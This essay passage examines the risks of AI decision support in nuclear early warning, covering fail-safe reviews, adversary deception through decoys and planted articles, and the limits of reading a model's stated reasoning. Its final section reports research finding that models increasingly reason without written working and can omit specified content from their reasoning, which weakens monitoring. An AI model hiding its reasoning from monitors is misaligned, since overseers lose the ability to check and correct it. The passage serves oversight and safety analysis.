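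B can fix this part of the problem without A's help. If the people who maintain B's warning software had a dated record of B's own exercises, patrols and deceptions, they could check whether A's last dispersal had followed something B did. The deceptions would be the hardest to include, because few people know about them and their planners have good reasons to keep them secret.

### Fail-safe reviews

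A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of a country's nuclear forces and related systems to find ways they could contribute to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), calls for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct reviews that take account of AI.

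Williams argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. She wants governments to review not only launch decisions but also intelligence analysis and decision support, where AI could affect how leaders judge an adversary's intentions. Such a review would cover B's software, which many promises of human control leave out.

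But B's software behaves as designed and would pass a check against its specification. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to pick out the figures that affect the estimate most and ask where each one came from. B's designers assumed that A disperses its launchers in only 2 per cent of crises in which it does not mean to attack. The reviewer would find the error in an afternoon if that figure came from B's own manuals, but would need another expert to challenge it if it came from a respected expert on A.

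The choice of reviewers therefore matters. According to Williams, most developers of advanced models know little about how nuclear forces operate, and many of the people who run those forces or make policy for them know little about advanced AI. The Board found a similar division in the 1980s. Most American warning officers were military personnel on two-year postings, not necessarily trained in Soviet affairs, and specialists on the Soviet Union seldom knew much about warning. The warning officers often lost disputes with these specialists, but in 1984 it was the senior intelligence officer for warning who objected that the August estimate was too categorical.

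Reviewers can be independent of the software's designers and still share their view of A. B could reduce that risk by including people who have lived in A, historians who have worked in its archives and specialists from allied countries. Secrecy would exclude many of them, but B could let outsiders examine its assumptions about A without showing them the sensors or the code. An assumption such as "A disperses launchers only before firing" reveals little about how B's satellites work, though it might reveal more about what B fears.

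Reviews have a good chance of catching ordinary faults, such as the lack of a test computer that contributed to NORAD's false alarm in 1979. Williams gives no example of a review finding a mistaken belief about an adversary.

### Scarce cases, changing doctrine and deception

Any of these checks would be more convincing if B could test it on real nuclear crises and see whether it distinguished good models of the adversary from bad ones. But there are too few such crises, and language models may have been trained on accounts of how the famous ones ended. Testing on a crisis that is still unfolding avoids the second problem.

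*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes models' assessments of a crisis on 27 February 2026, just before it became open war. All the models assessed that American strikes might be imminent, but they disagreed about the talks in Geneva. Some gave great weight to Omani mediators' reports of "significant progress" and rated Washington more likely to rely on sanctions. Others described the military build-up as having gained its own momentum. Models can therefore interpret the same diplomatic signals very differently. A single outcome cannot show which model reasons best, since one that predicted war may have been right for a bad reason. A conventional war is also an uncertain guide to a nuclear one.

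A model that passes can also go out of date. A may revise its doctrine in secret, or a new leader may ignore it. The 1983 study of intelligence failures warned that early judgments tend to persist and to narrow what agencies look for afterwards. Certifying that B's software has passed its review could have the same effect. B could decide in advance what would trigger a new test, such as a change of leader in A or several dispersals that were not followed by an attack.

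A may also deceive B, as Russian writing on reflexive control recommends. The more clearly B's software lists what would lower its estimate, the more a leak of that list would help A. If A learned that the software lowers its estimate when warheads stay in their depots, it could leave decoys there. It could also publish articles giving peaceful reasons for dispersing its launchers, hoping that B's language model would find them. Testing under rival doctrines would show B how much its estimate depended on those articles, though it would not by itself reveal the deception.

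### Reading a model's reasons

A language model usually writes out its reasoning, so B's analysts might hope to find the wrong assumption by reading it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains that developers commonly use one AI model to check another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make such checks possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

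One reason is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. Without showing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to.

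These tests concerned mathematics and the monitoring of AI agents. The reasoning B's model gives can mislead even if nobody has told the model to hide anything. It could estimate a 31 per cent chance of attack and write a sensible paragraph about radio traffic and cancelled leave. An analyst who checked every sentence would find no mistake, but the paragraph would omit the assumption about dispersal that had produced most of the figure.

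B would learn more by changing what the model reads and checking whether its estimate changes. Suppose the model cites a line in its briefing which says that A disperses launchers only before firing. The engineers could delete the line and run the model again. If the estimate fell to 2 per cent, they would have good evidence that the line mattered. If it stayed at 31 per cent, the model might have learned the same assumption in training, or the reason it gave might have had nothing to do with its answer.
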